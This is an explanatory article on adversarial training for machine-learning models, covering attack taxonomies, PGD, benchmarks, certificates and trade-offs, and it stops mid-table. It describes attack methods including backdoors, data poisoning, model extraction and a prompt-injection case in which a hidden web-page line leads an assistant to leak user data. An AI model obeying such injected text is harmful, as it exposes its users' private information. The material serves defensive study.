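# Scope and limits of adversarial training as a defence against machine-learning attacks

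## Adversarial training and the main kinds of attack

Adversarial training is meant to make a machine-learning model harder to fool. The developer alters each training input, within a stated limit, to increase the model's error as much as possible, then trains the model to give the correct answer on the altered version. If the training works, similar alterations fail once the model is in use. Researchers developed the method mainly on image classifiers, which assign a picture to one class from a fixed list, and later applied it to other models, including language models.

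Adversarial training addresses a weakness that was known before modern neural networks. By 2004 researchers had shown that small edits could get spam past simple filters. In 2013 Christian Szegedy's group and Battista Biggio's group independently found an efficient way to compute such edits using the model's gradient, which measures how fast the error changes as each input value changes. An input altered in this way is an adversarial example, and using one against a finished model is an evasion attack. An altered picture often looks the same as the original to a person. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, credit Ian Goodfellow and colleagues with introducing adversarial training and still count it among the three most promising defences against evasion. The other two are randomized smoothing, which takes the model's most likely answer under random noise,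 and formal verification, which tries to prove mathematically that no small change can alter the output.

Evasion is only one of the things an attacker can do to a machine-learning system, though, and most of the others work quite differently.

### How attacks differ

Vassilev and colleagues wrote their catalogue of attacks for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency for measurement and technical standards. NIST's first attempt was a draft by Tabassi, Burns and colleagues, *A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2019), which was replaced by a new series in 2023. Hamin and four co-authors, including Vassilev and Oprea, have now drafted the next edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026), which is open for comment until 18 December 2026. The draft uses "SI", for Super Intelligence, where NIST used to write "AI". The same term now heads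 the agency's general topic page, *Super intelligence* (NIST, 2017), last modified in September 2026. Apart from that word, the draft's abstract is close to the 2025 one and arranges attacks in the same way, by stage, goal, capability and knowledge. The emphasis is new. In its announcement, NIST (2026) described the draft as focused on attacks on agentic systems, meaning models that carry out tasks with tools, and pointed to a separate index of those attacks.

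The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) names two other prominent catalogues, MITRE ATLAS and the OWASP Top 10 for language models, and notes that NIST did not intend its own definitions to be exhaustive. But the NIST scheme suits questions about defences because it sorts attacks by when they happen and what the attacker can access or change, which largely determine whether a given defence acts where the attack occurs.

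Attacks differ first in when they happen. During training, an attacker may gain access to the data, the labels, the code, or the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts). After deployment, the weights are usually fixed, and the attacker works through the model's inputs and outputs.

Attacks also differ in what the attacker can control. For predictive models, which output a class or a number, Vassilev and colleagues list six capabilities: control of the training data, the model, the inputs at test time and the source code, plus query access (the ability to send inputs and read the answers) and a label limit. The label limit is a restriction under which the attacker can alter training examples but cannot choose their labels, as when someone submits a malware file to a service that does its own labelling. For generative models, which produce text or images, the list also includes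 control of resources that the model reads while it works, such as web pages.

Attacks are also classified by the attacker's aim. An availability attack makes the system useless or slow for everyone. An integrity attack makes it produce outputs that suit the attacker, including plain wrong answers and hidden behaviour triggered by a signal. A privacy attack extracts information about the training data or the model, so stealing a copy of a model counts as a privacy attack in this scheme. The usual term in conventional computer security is "confidentiality". For generative models, the scheme adds a fourth category, misuse, which means getting a system to give help that its owner has tried to block.

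| Attack | Stage | What the attacker controls | Aim | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Use | The input | A wrong output | Someone puts stickers on a stop sign, and a classifier reads it as a speed limit. |
| Data poisoning | Training | Part of the training data, sometimes the labels | Wrong outputs, in general or on chosen inputs | Spammers send a mail service millions of messages so that its filter learns to let later ones through. |
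| Backdoor | Training, then use | Training data and later the input, or the weights or code | Hidden behaviour | A classifier works normally until a picture contains a small patch, the trigger, and then gives the attacker's chosen class. |
| Model poisoning | Training or supply | The weights | Wrong outputs or hidden behaviour | A supplier offers a ready-made model whose planted behaviour survives the buyer's further training. |
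| Membership inference | Use | Queries | Private data | Someone works out from a medical model's answers that a neighbour's record was in a study of a rare disease. |
| Model inversion | Use | Queries or the weights | Private data | Someone reconstructs a typical face for one name in a face-recognition model. |
| Model extraction | Use | Queries | A copy of the model | A rival sends inputs to a paid prediction service and fits its own model to the answers. |
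| Prompt injection and jailbreaks | Use | The prompt, or a document the model reads | Wrong outputs, private data or blocked help | A hidden line in a web page leads an assistant to pass on its user's private information. |

Adversarial training addresses the kind of attack in the first row. Several of the other kinds have also happened outside the laboratory. In 2016 Microsoft took down its Tay chatbot, which updated itself from conversations on Twitter, after users poisoned it in less than a day. At about the same time, attackers made several large attempts to poison Gmail's spam filter, and someone fed the VirusTotal malware service near-copies of one ransomware family so that it would misclassify that family. In each case the model was still learning from new data after release, so outsiders could interfere with its training.

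The real evasion cases that Vassilev and colleagues collect are less mathematical than those in the research literature. In the second half of 2020, the identity service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks with masks, deepfakes and pictures of other people. In another case, researchers examined 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, and none had computed an optimal change of the kind used in adversarial training.

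Attackers also differ in what they know. In a white-box attack, they know everything, including the model's weights, and can compute gradients directly. In a black-box attack, they can only send queries, but recent methods typically evade a classifier with fewer than 1,000 queries. They can also build adversarial examples on a substitute model of their own and try them on the target, which is called a transfer attack. In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows which defence is in place and designs around it. A threat model specifies what an attacker wants, knows and can change, and at which stage. Any claim that a model is "robust" is incomplete without one.

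### The min-max problem

The form of adversarial training that most later work builds on comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They wrote the threat model into the training objective itself:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is an input, a list of numbers such as pixel values, and $y$ is its correct label. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over $\mathcal{D}$, the distribution that inputs and labels come from; in practice the developer averages over a training set. The model's weights are $\theta$, and the loss $L$ is a number that grows as the model's answer gets further from the label. The attacker adds an alteration $\delta$, chosen from the set $\mathcal{S}$, to the input. Adding each alteration in $\mathcal{S}$ to $x$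 gives the perturbation set, which contains all the altered versions of $x$ that the threat model allows.

For a fixed model, the inner maximum finds the allowed alteration that increases the loss most. The outer minimum then finds weights that make this worst-case loss small on average. Without the inner maximum, the formula describes ordinary training.

For images, Mądry and colleagues mostly let the attacker change each pixel independently by at most $\varepsilon$, the perturbation budget. The perturbation set is then a box around the original image, called an "$\ell_\infty$ ball". Other kinds of attacker are modelled with sets of other shapes. One common alternative limits the straight-line distance between the original and altered images, measured by the $\ell_2$ norm, so a large change to a few pixels can use as much of the budget as a small change to many.

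This formulation is attractive because it targets a whole class of attacks, whereas earlier defences mostly targeted particular known ones. If the loss is small for every allowed $\delta$, no allowed attack can succeed, including ones that nobody has invented yet. Mądry and colleagues trace the min-max idea to the statistician Abraham Wald, who worked on such problems from 1939, long before deep learning.

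### A classifier with two features

Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large neural network, but it is easy to compute for a linear classifier. For example, a linear classifier might have two input features, weights of (2, −1), and a bias (a constant added to the score) of 0. Its score is then twice the first feature minus the second. A positive score means the label "positive", and a negative score means the label "negative".

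The input (0.6, 0.5) scores 1.2 − 0.5 = 0.7, and its correct label is "positive". An attacker can move each feature by at most 0.2. To lower the score, the attacker reduces the first feature, whose weight is positive, and raises the second, whose weight is negative. The worst input in the box is the corner (0.4, 0.7), where the score falls by 0.6 to 0.1 and the predicted label stays positive. With a budget of 0.3, the worst corner is (0.3, 0.8), where the score falls by 0.9 to −0.2 and the predicted label becomes negative.

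In general, the largest possible fall is the budget times the sum of the weights' absolute values, which here is $\varepsilon \times (2 + 1) = 3\varepsilon$. This proves that, for this small model, the input is safe up to a budget of 0.7/3, or about 0.233. It also shows that models are fragile because the attacker can move every feature slightly in the harmful direction at once, and an image has thousands of features, whereas this input has only two.

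### Projected gradient descent

For a neural network, Mądry and colleagues approximate the inner maximum by projected gradient descent, or PGD. (The name is a convention: the attacker climbs the loss, which amounts to descending its negative.) One round of training on one input goes like this:

1. Start from a random point in the perturbation set around $x$.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, with the weights held fixed.
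3. Take a step of size $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss. In the box version only the sign of the gradient matters, so every feature moves up or down by exactly $\alpha$.
4. If the step has left the perturbation set, project back to the nearest point inside it. For a box this means cutting each feature off at the edge.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times.
6. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights at the altered input, with the correct label, and move the weights a little way in the direction that lowers the loss.

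As a formula, steps 2 to 4 are

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

where $x^t$ is the altered input after $t$ steps, $\nabla_x L$ is the gradient with respect to the input, $\mathrm{sgn}$ keeps only the plus or minus sign of each entry, and $\Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}$ is the projection.

The two-feature classifier illustrates the procedure, with a budget of 0.2, a step size of 0.15 and, for simplicity, a start at the original point (0.6, 0.5). The loss rises as the score falls, so the sign of the gradient is minus for the first feature and plus for the second. The first step leads to (0.45, 0.65), with a score of 0.25. The second would lead to (0.30, 0.80), where the label flips, but this point is 0.3 from the original in each feature, so the projection brings it back to (0.40, 0.70). Further steps change nothing because this is already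 the worst corner of the allowed region.

The weights are then updated. With the usual logistic loss, a learning rate of 0.1 and the bias held at 0, one update at (0.40, 0.70) changes them from (2, −1) to about (2.019, −0.967), which raises the worst score within the budget from 0.10 to 0.13. An ordinary training step, taken at the unaltered input, would give weights of about (2.020, −0.983) and a worst score of 0.12. The gap is tiny after one update, but the ordinary step slightly increases the sum of the weights' absolute values, and so the damage a given budget can do, while the adversarial step reduces both.

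Real runs differ mainly in scale. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, Mądry and colleagues used 40 steps of 0.01 and a budget of 0.3. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, they trained with 7 steps of 2 and a budget of 8, with pixel values from 0 to 255. In both cases the steps could add up to more than the budget, which is why the projection matters. Training with seven attack steps takes roughly eight gradient computations for each weight update, while ordinary training takes one.

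The older fast gradient sign method needs less computation than PGD because it takes a single step of size $\varepsilon$. Mądry and colleagues found that when $\varepsilon$ was large, networks trained on these one-step examples learned to handle that narrow set of alterations but had no robustness against PGD.

There is no proof that PGD finds the true maximum for a neural network. The loss has many separate peaks within the perturbation set, and a gradient method can stop at any of them. "Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" reports an experiment that restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five examples per dataset and compared the final losses. The peaks lay far apart but were of nearly the same height, with no outliers. On this evidence, the paper conjectures that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD, though it allows that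 isolated higher peaks might exist. The weight update also lacks a proof. Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimization, justifies taking the gradient at the worst-case input, but its conditions fail for these networks, so the paper relies on the observation that the worst-case loss fell during training. The guarantee in the formula therefore applies to an exact solution, while developers in practice have an approximate one that has held up against the attacks people have tried.

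### What the formula takes for granted

Even an exact solution would protect only against the rather limited attacker that the formula describes. This attacker acts after training, chooses $\delta$ from $\mathcal{S}$, and wants the model to give a wrong answer.

Adversarial training needs correct training data, because the inner maximum measures the loss against the label $y$, whether or not that label is right. If someone has relabelled (0.6, 0.5) as "negative", the loss rises with the score. PGD then raises the score instead of lowering it, moving the input to (0.8, 0.3), and the update pushes the weights towards answering "negative" there. The procedure is working as designed, but it makes a wrong answer robust. The weights and the code must also be free of tampering, since the formula has no term for a model that arrives with planted behaviour.

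The developer also has to know the perturbation set. The two-feature classifier is safe on (0.6, 0.5) when each feature may move by up to 0.2. An attacker who moves only the first feature, by 0.4, reaches (0.2, 0.5), which scores −0.1, and the label flips. This is the same total movement as at the worst corner of the box, but all of it is in one feature. Making the set very large does not solve the problem, because the original label has to stay correct for everything inside it. Mądry and colleagues point out that an attacker who may change every pixel by more than half its range can turn any picture into a uniform grey, which no classifier could get right. They chose the box as a rough stand-in for "looks the same to a person" and left better notions of similarity to later research.

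Finally, $L$ measures only prediction error, so the formula does not account for other harms. Suppose the two-feature classifier answers queries with its score. Someone who queries (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) receives 0, 2 and −1, which are the bias and the two weights. That person now has an exact copy of the model, even though it made no mistakes. Private data can also leak without a prediction error. One widely used membership-inference attack guesses that a record was in the training set if the model's loss on it is below a threshold, because training lowers the loss on the records it uses.

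### Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and attack success rate

Three measures are common in research on adversarial training. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs the model gets right. Robust accuracy is the share it still gets right under a stated attack and budget. Attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the attacker gets the intended output.

Five test inputs for the two-feature classifier show how they relate. The last two columns give the score after the worst alteration within each budget.

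| Input | Correct label | Score | Worst score, budget 0.2 | Worst score, budget 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.5) | positive | 0.7 | 0.1 | −0.2 |
| (0.9, 0.2) | positive | 1.6 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| (0.3, 0.4) | positive | 0.2 | −0.4 | −0.7 |
| (0.1, 0.9) | negative | −0.7 | −0.1 | 0.2 |
| (0.5, 0.7) | negative | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.2 |

The model gets the first four right and the last one wrong, so its clean accuracy is 80 per cent. With an attack budget of 0.2, three answers stay correct, so its robust accuracy is 60 per cent. With a budget of 0.3, only one does, and robust accuracy drops to 20 per cent. Robust accuracy therefore depends on the budget, and a figure reported without one means very little.

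Attack success rate depends on what counts as an attempt. Researchers often leave out inputs that the model already gets wrong, since these need no attack. On the remaining four inputs, the attack succeeds once (25 per cent) with a budget of 0.2 and three times (75 per cent) with a budget of 0.3. These figures and the robust accuracies do not add up to 100 per cent because their denominators differ. In a targeted attack, where the attacker wants one particular wrong class, any other error counts as a failure. Attack success rate can also be used for attacks where robust accuracy makes little sense. For a backdoor, it is the share of inputs containing the trigger for which the model gives the attacker's chosen output.

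Measured robust accuracy depends on the attack as well as the budget. Suppose a tester allows changes of 0.3 but uses a weak attack that changes only the first feature. The largest fall is then 0.6 and three of the five answers stay correct, so the tester reports a robust accuracy of 60 per cent, when the true figure at that budget is 20 per cent. The true figure for a neural network is usually impractical to compute, so a robust accuracy measured with any particular attack is an upper limit that a better attack could lower.

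## What adversarial training achieves against small input changes

An ordinary image classifier has almost no resistance to small, well-chosen changes. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended models, includes one undefended network for comparison. It classifies 94.78 per cent of CIFAR-10's test images correctly, but its accuracy falls to zero when an attacker may change each pixel value by up to 8 out of 255. Under the same limit, the best adversarially trained models now classify roughly three quarters of the images correctly. Reaching that level took about a decade, and many rival defences from those years failed under closer testing.

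### From Szegedy to Mądry

Szegedy's group mixed adversarial examples into its training data in 2013, but its method of finding them was too slow for regular use. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Szegedy made the idea practical with the fast gradient sign method, which needed only one gradient per altered image. On MNIST, with a perturbation budget of 0.25, training on such images cut one network's error rate on them from 89.4 per cent to 17.9 per cent.

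That result came from the same one-step attack the network had trained on. Because such training could fail against PGD, Mądry and colleagues trained on PGD examples instead. In 2017 their CIFAR-10 network was 45.8 per cent accurate against a 20-step PGD attack with a budget of 8/255. RobustBench, which uses much stronger attacks, now lists their model at 44.04 per cent, a smaller drop than most defences of that age have had.

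### Gradient masking

Many of the others relied on gradient masking, which makes the gradient useless to an attacker without making the model's answers any more stable. Suppose the developer of the two-feature classifier rounds each feature to the nearest 0.1 before computing the score. A tiny change in the input then almost never changes the score, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. PGD never moves from its starting point, and the tester may report that the attack failed. Yet the altered input (0.3, 0.8) still gets a score of −0.2 and the wrong label, as before.

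*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), by Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, describes how to attack such models. For a step like rounding, the attacker runs the real model forwards but computes the gradient as if the rounding were absent, a method called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). For a defence that adds randomness, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a single conference and found that seven depended on masked gradients. They broke six of those completely and one partly. They could not overturn the claims for Mądry's method, another of the nine.

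One-step adversarial training can produce masking. Training can lower the loss by bending the loss surface so that a single gradient step lands on a harmless point, even when a damaging one lies nearby. Masking is much harder to sustain against an attack that recomputes the gradient after every step, but multi-step adversarial training is not entirely immune. *Auto-ART* (2026) cites evidence of masking under some settings in TRADES, a popular variant that balances accuracy on the original image against the stability of the answer under attack.

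### How AutoAttack and RobustBench measure robustness

After 2018 it was clear that a defence's own designers were often poor judges of it. Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein's AutoAttack (2020) gave everyone the same test, with no settings to tune. It combines four attacks:

- APGD-CE is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size.
- APGD-T does the same but aims at particular wrong classes, using a loss that does not change when the model's scores are rescaled.
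- FAB looks for the smallest change that flips the answer.
- Square Attack uses no gradients at all. It changes random square patches and keeps the changes that help, so masking gradients does not stop it.

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail. According to *Auto-ART*, Croce and Hein retested more than 50 defended models and often found that earlier figures were more than ten percentage points too high.

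RobustBench tests submitted models with AutoAttack and publishes the results. It generally requires models to have usable gradients, contain no randomness and run no optimization loop when computing an output. According to RobustBench, defences that break these rules often just make gradient attacks harder, but it makes an exception for those with a provable guarantee.

A defence can also inflate its score on a standard test, even unintentionally, so the RobustBench leaderboard accepts results from adaptive attacks and ranks models by the lowest robust accuracy found. For example, *MeanSparse* (2024) blocks small variations around the average in the internal features of an adversarially trained model. On CIFAR-10 it raised the leading model's AutoAttack score from 73.71 to 75.28 per cent, but an attack using BPDA then reduced accuracy to 73.10 per cent, below the original model's score. Another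 entry fell from 71.28 to 64.20 per cent when testers used adversarial examples generated against the model it was built from. Four defences near the bottom of the leaderboard have clean accuracies of about 89 to 94 per cent but robust accuracies below 1.5 per cent.

### The best current results

Most of the progress since Mądry's model has come from more data and larger networks. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so developers now use image generators to make millions more. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, used 300 million synthetic images to reach 73.71 per cent, which is still the highest score on the leaderboard. Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, reached 74.97 per cent with a different architecture.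 Their model is not on the leaderboard, and the figure comes from AutoAttack alone.

Wu and colleagues also measured how much the synthetic images help. A smaller version of their model, trained only on the original images, had a clean accuracy of 77.2 per cent and a robust accuracy of 56.9 per cent against PGD. When nine tenths of the training images were synthetic, the figures rose to 94.4 and 73.8 per cent.

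ImageNet has larger photographs in 1,000 classes, and the usual budget is half as big, at 4/255. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists a MeanSparse model as the most robust ImageNet entry on RobustBench, with 62.12 per cent accuracy under AutoAttack. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports 71.0 per cent on 5,000 test images, apparently the highest published score, for a model with about a billion parameters that was trained on more than a billion images from the web.

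| Dataset and budget | Model | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Undefended network on RobustBench | 94.78 | 0.0 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Mądry and colleagues | 87.14 | 44.04 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.68 | 73.71 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wu and colleagues | 95.76 | 74.97 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | Top model on RobustBench | 75.22 | 42.66 |
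| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | Wu and colleagues | 82.45 | 44.07 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Top RobustBench model in Bunzel | 78.80 | 62.12 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Wang and colleagues | 83.9 | 71.0 |

CIFAR-100 has the same kind of small photographs as CIFAR-10 but sorts them into 100 classes, and even the best models classify fewer than half of its test images correctly under attack.

### How far scaling can go

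Bartoldson and colleagues tried to predict where this progress ends. They trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on synthetic datasets of varying size and quality. They then fitted formulas to the results. With perfect synthetic data, the main one reduces to

$$L(N,D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

where $L$ is the loss, which mixes clean and adversarial performance, $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training images. The other letters are constants estimated from the training runs. A larger network shrinks the first term and more data shrinks the second, but $E$ remains however large both become. Converted to accuracy, this limit is about 90 per cent.

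The formulas also suggested that the previous record-holder was too large for the amount of data it was trained on. A network with less than a third of its parameters, trained on more images with the same computation, did about one percentage point better. But the returns diminish quickly. Bartoldson and colleagues' best model took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations to train, and they estimate that human-level robustness would take about 10³⁰. That is up to a billion times as many, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end chips. The exponent is only a rough guide, because the estimate extrapolates a very long way from one family of networks on one small dataset. It also assumes present methods, and Bartoldson and colleagues call for better algorithms.

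The predicted limit of 90 per cent prompted a check on the benchmark itself. Three members of the team and GPT-4 looked at the 2,629 altered images that the best model got wrong. They judged 727 invalid because the alteration had removed any clear sign of the original object or produced what looked like a different one. If people got all the other images right, average human accuracy on the full set would be 90.46 per cent, close to the predicted limit. Without the invalid images, the model's robust accuracy rises from 73.71 to 79.49 per cent. Three team members are a very small sample, and the attacks were aimed at the model rather than at them. Still, some of the remaining errors on CIFAR-10 probably reflect faults in the test, and a score of 100 per cent may be neither possible nor desirable.

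On ImageNet there is no sign of a ceiling yet. Wang and colleagues increased network size, dataset size and training length together, and both clean and robust accuracy kept rising. Their best model used about 12 times the computation of the previous record-holder, rather than about 250 times, because they did most of the training on shrunken images with two-step attacks and finished with a short period on full-size images with three-step attacks. These results do not contradict the CIFAR-10 forecast, since their robust accuracy of 71 per cent is well below the forecast ceiling of 90 and the allowed input changes are smaller.

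### Measured robustness and certificates

All these scores are upper bounds on robust accuracy, because a stronger attack might succeed where the tested ones failed. A certificate is a proof that no alteration within a given budget can change the model's answer for a particular image, so the share of test images with both a correct answer and a certificate is a lower bound.

Randomised smoothing is the best-known way to get certificates for large networks. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter set out its guarantee in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). The system makes many copies of an input, adds random Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to each, and returns the most common answer. If the leading class has a probability $p$ above one half, no alteration with an $\ell_2$ length below

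$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can change the smoothed answer. Here $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 0.9$, for example, $R$ is 0.5 × 1.28, or 0.64. The reason is that a short move shifts the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so the leading class cannot lose its majority. This holds for any underlying network and any attack within that length.

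The guarantee requires a lot of computation and is rather narrow. The system can only estimate $p$ by sampling, and Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per image to certify an answer with 99.9 per cent confidence. On ImageNet, they certified correct answers for 49 per cent of test images against changes of $\ell_2$ length up to 0.5, with pixel values from 0 to 1. The usual ImageNet attack may change every value by up to 4/255, which in a standard 224 × 224 colour image gives an $\ell_2$ length of up to about 6.1, so the certificate does not cover most of the changes the attack may make.

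Other methods build certificates from the network's structure and face similar limits. *LipShiFT* (2025) compares several certifiably robust CIFAR-10 models at an $\ell_2$ budget of 36/255, equivalent to changing one colour value of one pixel by 36 levels. One model on RobustBench does have proofs at the full 8/255 budget. Its provable accuracy is 32.24 per cent and its AutoAttack accuracy 32.64 per cent, so its true robustness is known almost exactly, but its clean accuracy is only 44.73 per cent. The leading adversarially trained models are far more accurate on every measured test, but nobody can prove that their robustness will hold against stronger attacks.

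### Computation and overfitting

Even without certificates, training a robust model takes much more computation than ordinary training. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that the usual ten-step attack makes each training step take about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. Wang and colleagues cite a range of 3 to 30 times for whole training runs.

Single-step training takes less compute, but it can lead to "catastrophic overfitting", in which the model suddenly loses nearly all its robustness to PGD while still resisting the one-step attack. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) describes a fast method that still collapsed in half of its runs, though it worked very well in the others. With an added safeguard, none of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed, and the average AutoAttack accuracy was 50.45 per cent. The only higher score in the comparison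 came from a multi-step method that used several times as much compute.

Multi-step training has a problem that develops more slowly, called robust overfitting. In ordinary training, developers can often continue long after a network has fitted its training data without harming its test accuracy. Leslie Rice, Eric Wong and Zico Kolter showed in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020) that in adversarial training, robust accuracy keeps improving on the training set but peaks and then falls on test images. In one example from *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), a network's accuracy against PGD peaked at 46.7 per cent and fell to 39.9 per cent by the end of training. Its clean accuracy fell only from 83.7 to 83.2 per cent, so a developer who tracked only clean accuracy would not have noticed the loss of robustness.

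The remedy is to test robustness on held-out images during training and keep the version that performs best. Rice and colleagues found that this early stopping alone matched nearly all the gains reported for newer training methods over PGD training. Plentiful synthetic data also seems to reduce the problem. Wu and colleagues trained on 50 million synthetic images and kept the final weights rather than selecting an earlier version.

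### The cost in clean accuracy

Adversarial training usually makes a model worse on unaltered inputs, and the loss grows with the training budget. Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, trained the same type of network on CIFAR-10 with five budgets and tested each against 20-step PGD:

| Training budget | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy at 2/255 (%) | Accuracy at 8/255 (%) |
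|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 95.09 | 8.94 | 0.00 |
| 1/255 | 93.09 | 76.80 | 20.50 |
| 2/255 | 91.11 | 79.28 | 28.68 |
| 4/255 | 88.51 | 78.61 | 36.57 |
| 8/255 | 84.07 | 75.82 | 43.10 |

Training with the smallest budget lowers clean accuracy by 2 points and greatly improves accuracy against weak attacks. Training with a budget of 8/255 lowers clean accuracy by 11 points. If every error mattered equally, the 8/255 model would beat the ordinary one only when attackers had altered more than about a fifth of all inputs. In practice, an error that an attacker has chosen may be much more harmful than a random one, but the calculation shows why a company that sees few attacks might prefer the ordinary model.

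Papers on robustness often leave out this loss of accuracy. Bunzel compared 186 robust models with ordinary models of the same or a similar architecture. The robust models were less accurate on average by 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, 8.5 on ImageNet and 17.5 on CIFAR-100. About half of the comparisons used a related architecture because no figure existed for the exact one. Some of the robust models had also trained on extra data, so the method itself may reduce accuracy by more than these figures. The best new models narrow the gap. Wu and colleagues' model has a clean accuracy of 95.76 per cent, which is higher than that of RobustBench's undefended network, although the best ordinary models reach 99.5 per cent.

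### Robust and non-robust features

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2019), by Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues, gives one explanation of why robustness can reduce accuracy, using an artificial problem that works roughly as follows. The label $y$ is +1 or −1. One strong feature is also +1 or −1 and agrees with the label 90 per cent of the time. There are also 100 weak features, each a random number with mean $0.3y$ and standard deviation 1. Each weak feature predicts the label poorly by itself, but their average has a standard deviation of only 0.1, so its sign matches the label about 99.9 per cent of the time. Ordinary training therefore favours the weak features.

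An attacker who can move every feature by up to 0.6 can shift the average of the weak features from $0.3y$ to $-0.3y$, which makes a classifier that relies on it wrong about 99.9 per cent of the time. The strong feature keeps its sign, so a classifier that uses it alone is 90 per cent accurate with or without the attack. Adversarial training pushes the model towards the strong feature, which lowers clean accuracy by almost 10 percentage points. More computation would not recover that accuracy, because the weak features are both informative and unsafe to rely on.

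Andrew Ilyas and colleagues argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that real images contain both kinds of pattern. They defined a feature as a function $f$ that turns an input into a number. It is useful if it agrees with the label on average, $\mathbb{E}[y f(x)] > 0$, and robust if it still does so after the worst allowed alteration:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} y f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0$$

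In the artificial problem, the attack lowers the strong feature's score from 0.8 to 0.2 and each weak feature's score from 0.3 to −0.3. The weak features are therefore useful but non-robust.

Ilyas and colleagues tested the idea by changing the training data but not the training method. In one experiment they rebuilt each CIFAR-10 training image so that it matched the original only in the features that an adversarially trained model used. They then trained a new network on these images in the ordinary way, with no attacks. It classified about 85 per cent of normal test images correctly. It also gained some robustness from the data, classifying about 48 per cent correctly under a small $\ell_2$ attack, compared with less than 5 per cent for a network trained on the original images.

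In their other main experiment, they took each training image, chose a new class at random, and altered the image slightly until an ordinary network gave that class. Then they changed the label to match. To a person, the resulting dataset looks badly mislabelled, with pictures of dogs marked "cat" and ships marked "frog". A new network trained only on this data still got about 63 per cent of normal, correctly labelled test images right, where guessing would give 10 per cent. When they instead used the same wrong label for every image of a given class, so that the visible object consistently matched the wrong answer, accuracy was still about 44 per cent. The new network could only have learned this from the tiny alterations, which must therefore contain patterns that help to classify real images.

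Reliance on non-robust features would explain why adversarial examples often work on models other than the one they were made for. Separate networks trained on similar data pick up many of the same non-robust features, so an alteration that exploits them in one network is likely to affect another. Ilyas and colleagues found that the architectures that learned most from the relabelled images were also the easiest to fool with transferred attacks. Adversarial training penalises reliance on non-robust features, so the model comes to depend more on patterns that survive the attack. Those patterns tend to be easier for people to recognise. When Tsipras and colleagues plotted which pixels most influenced an adversarially trained model, the result followed the outlines of objects, while for an ordinary model it looked like noise.

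The theory does not account for every adversarial example. In a published reply, Preetum Nakkiran constructed some that did not transfer to other networks and taught a new network nothing useful about real images. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) offer a competing explanation in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*. They studied the set of all images that a network assigns to one class with more than 90 per cent confidence. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, this set extends in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible directions, compared with 10 to 20 for real photographs of a class. As a result, nearly any picture is close to some image that the network confidently classifies as, for example, a cat. Across 18 networks, those with higher robust accuracy had sets with fewer dimensions, but even the most robust networks' sets had far more than real images do.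 Apart from a simplified mathematical model, the evidence for this link is correlational. It fits with other signs that robust networks do not process images as people do, such as the results of *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), a study of 21 robust ImageNet models.

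## Input changes that the training did not cover

Every robust accuracy quoted so far applies only if the attacker stays within the perturbation set used in training. Real attackers can make larger or different kinds of changes, and the protection then often shrinks or disappears.

The two-feature classifier with weights (2, −1) gives the input (0.6, 0.5) a score of 0.7 and withstands changes of 0.2 in both features. The table lists five kinds of change that this guarantee does not cover.

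| Change | What the attacker does | Example |
|---|---|---|
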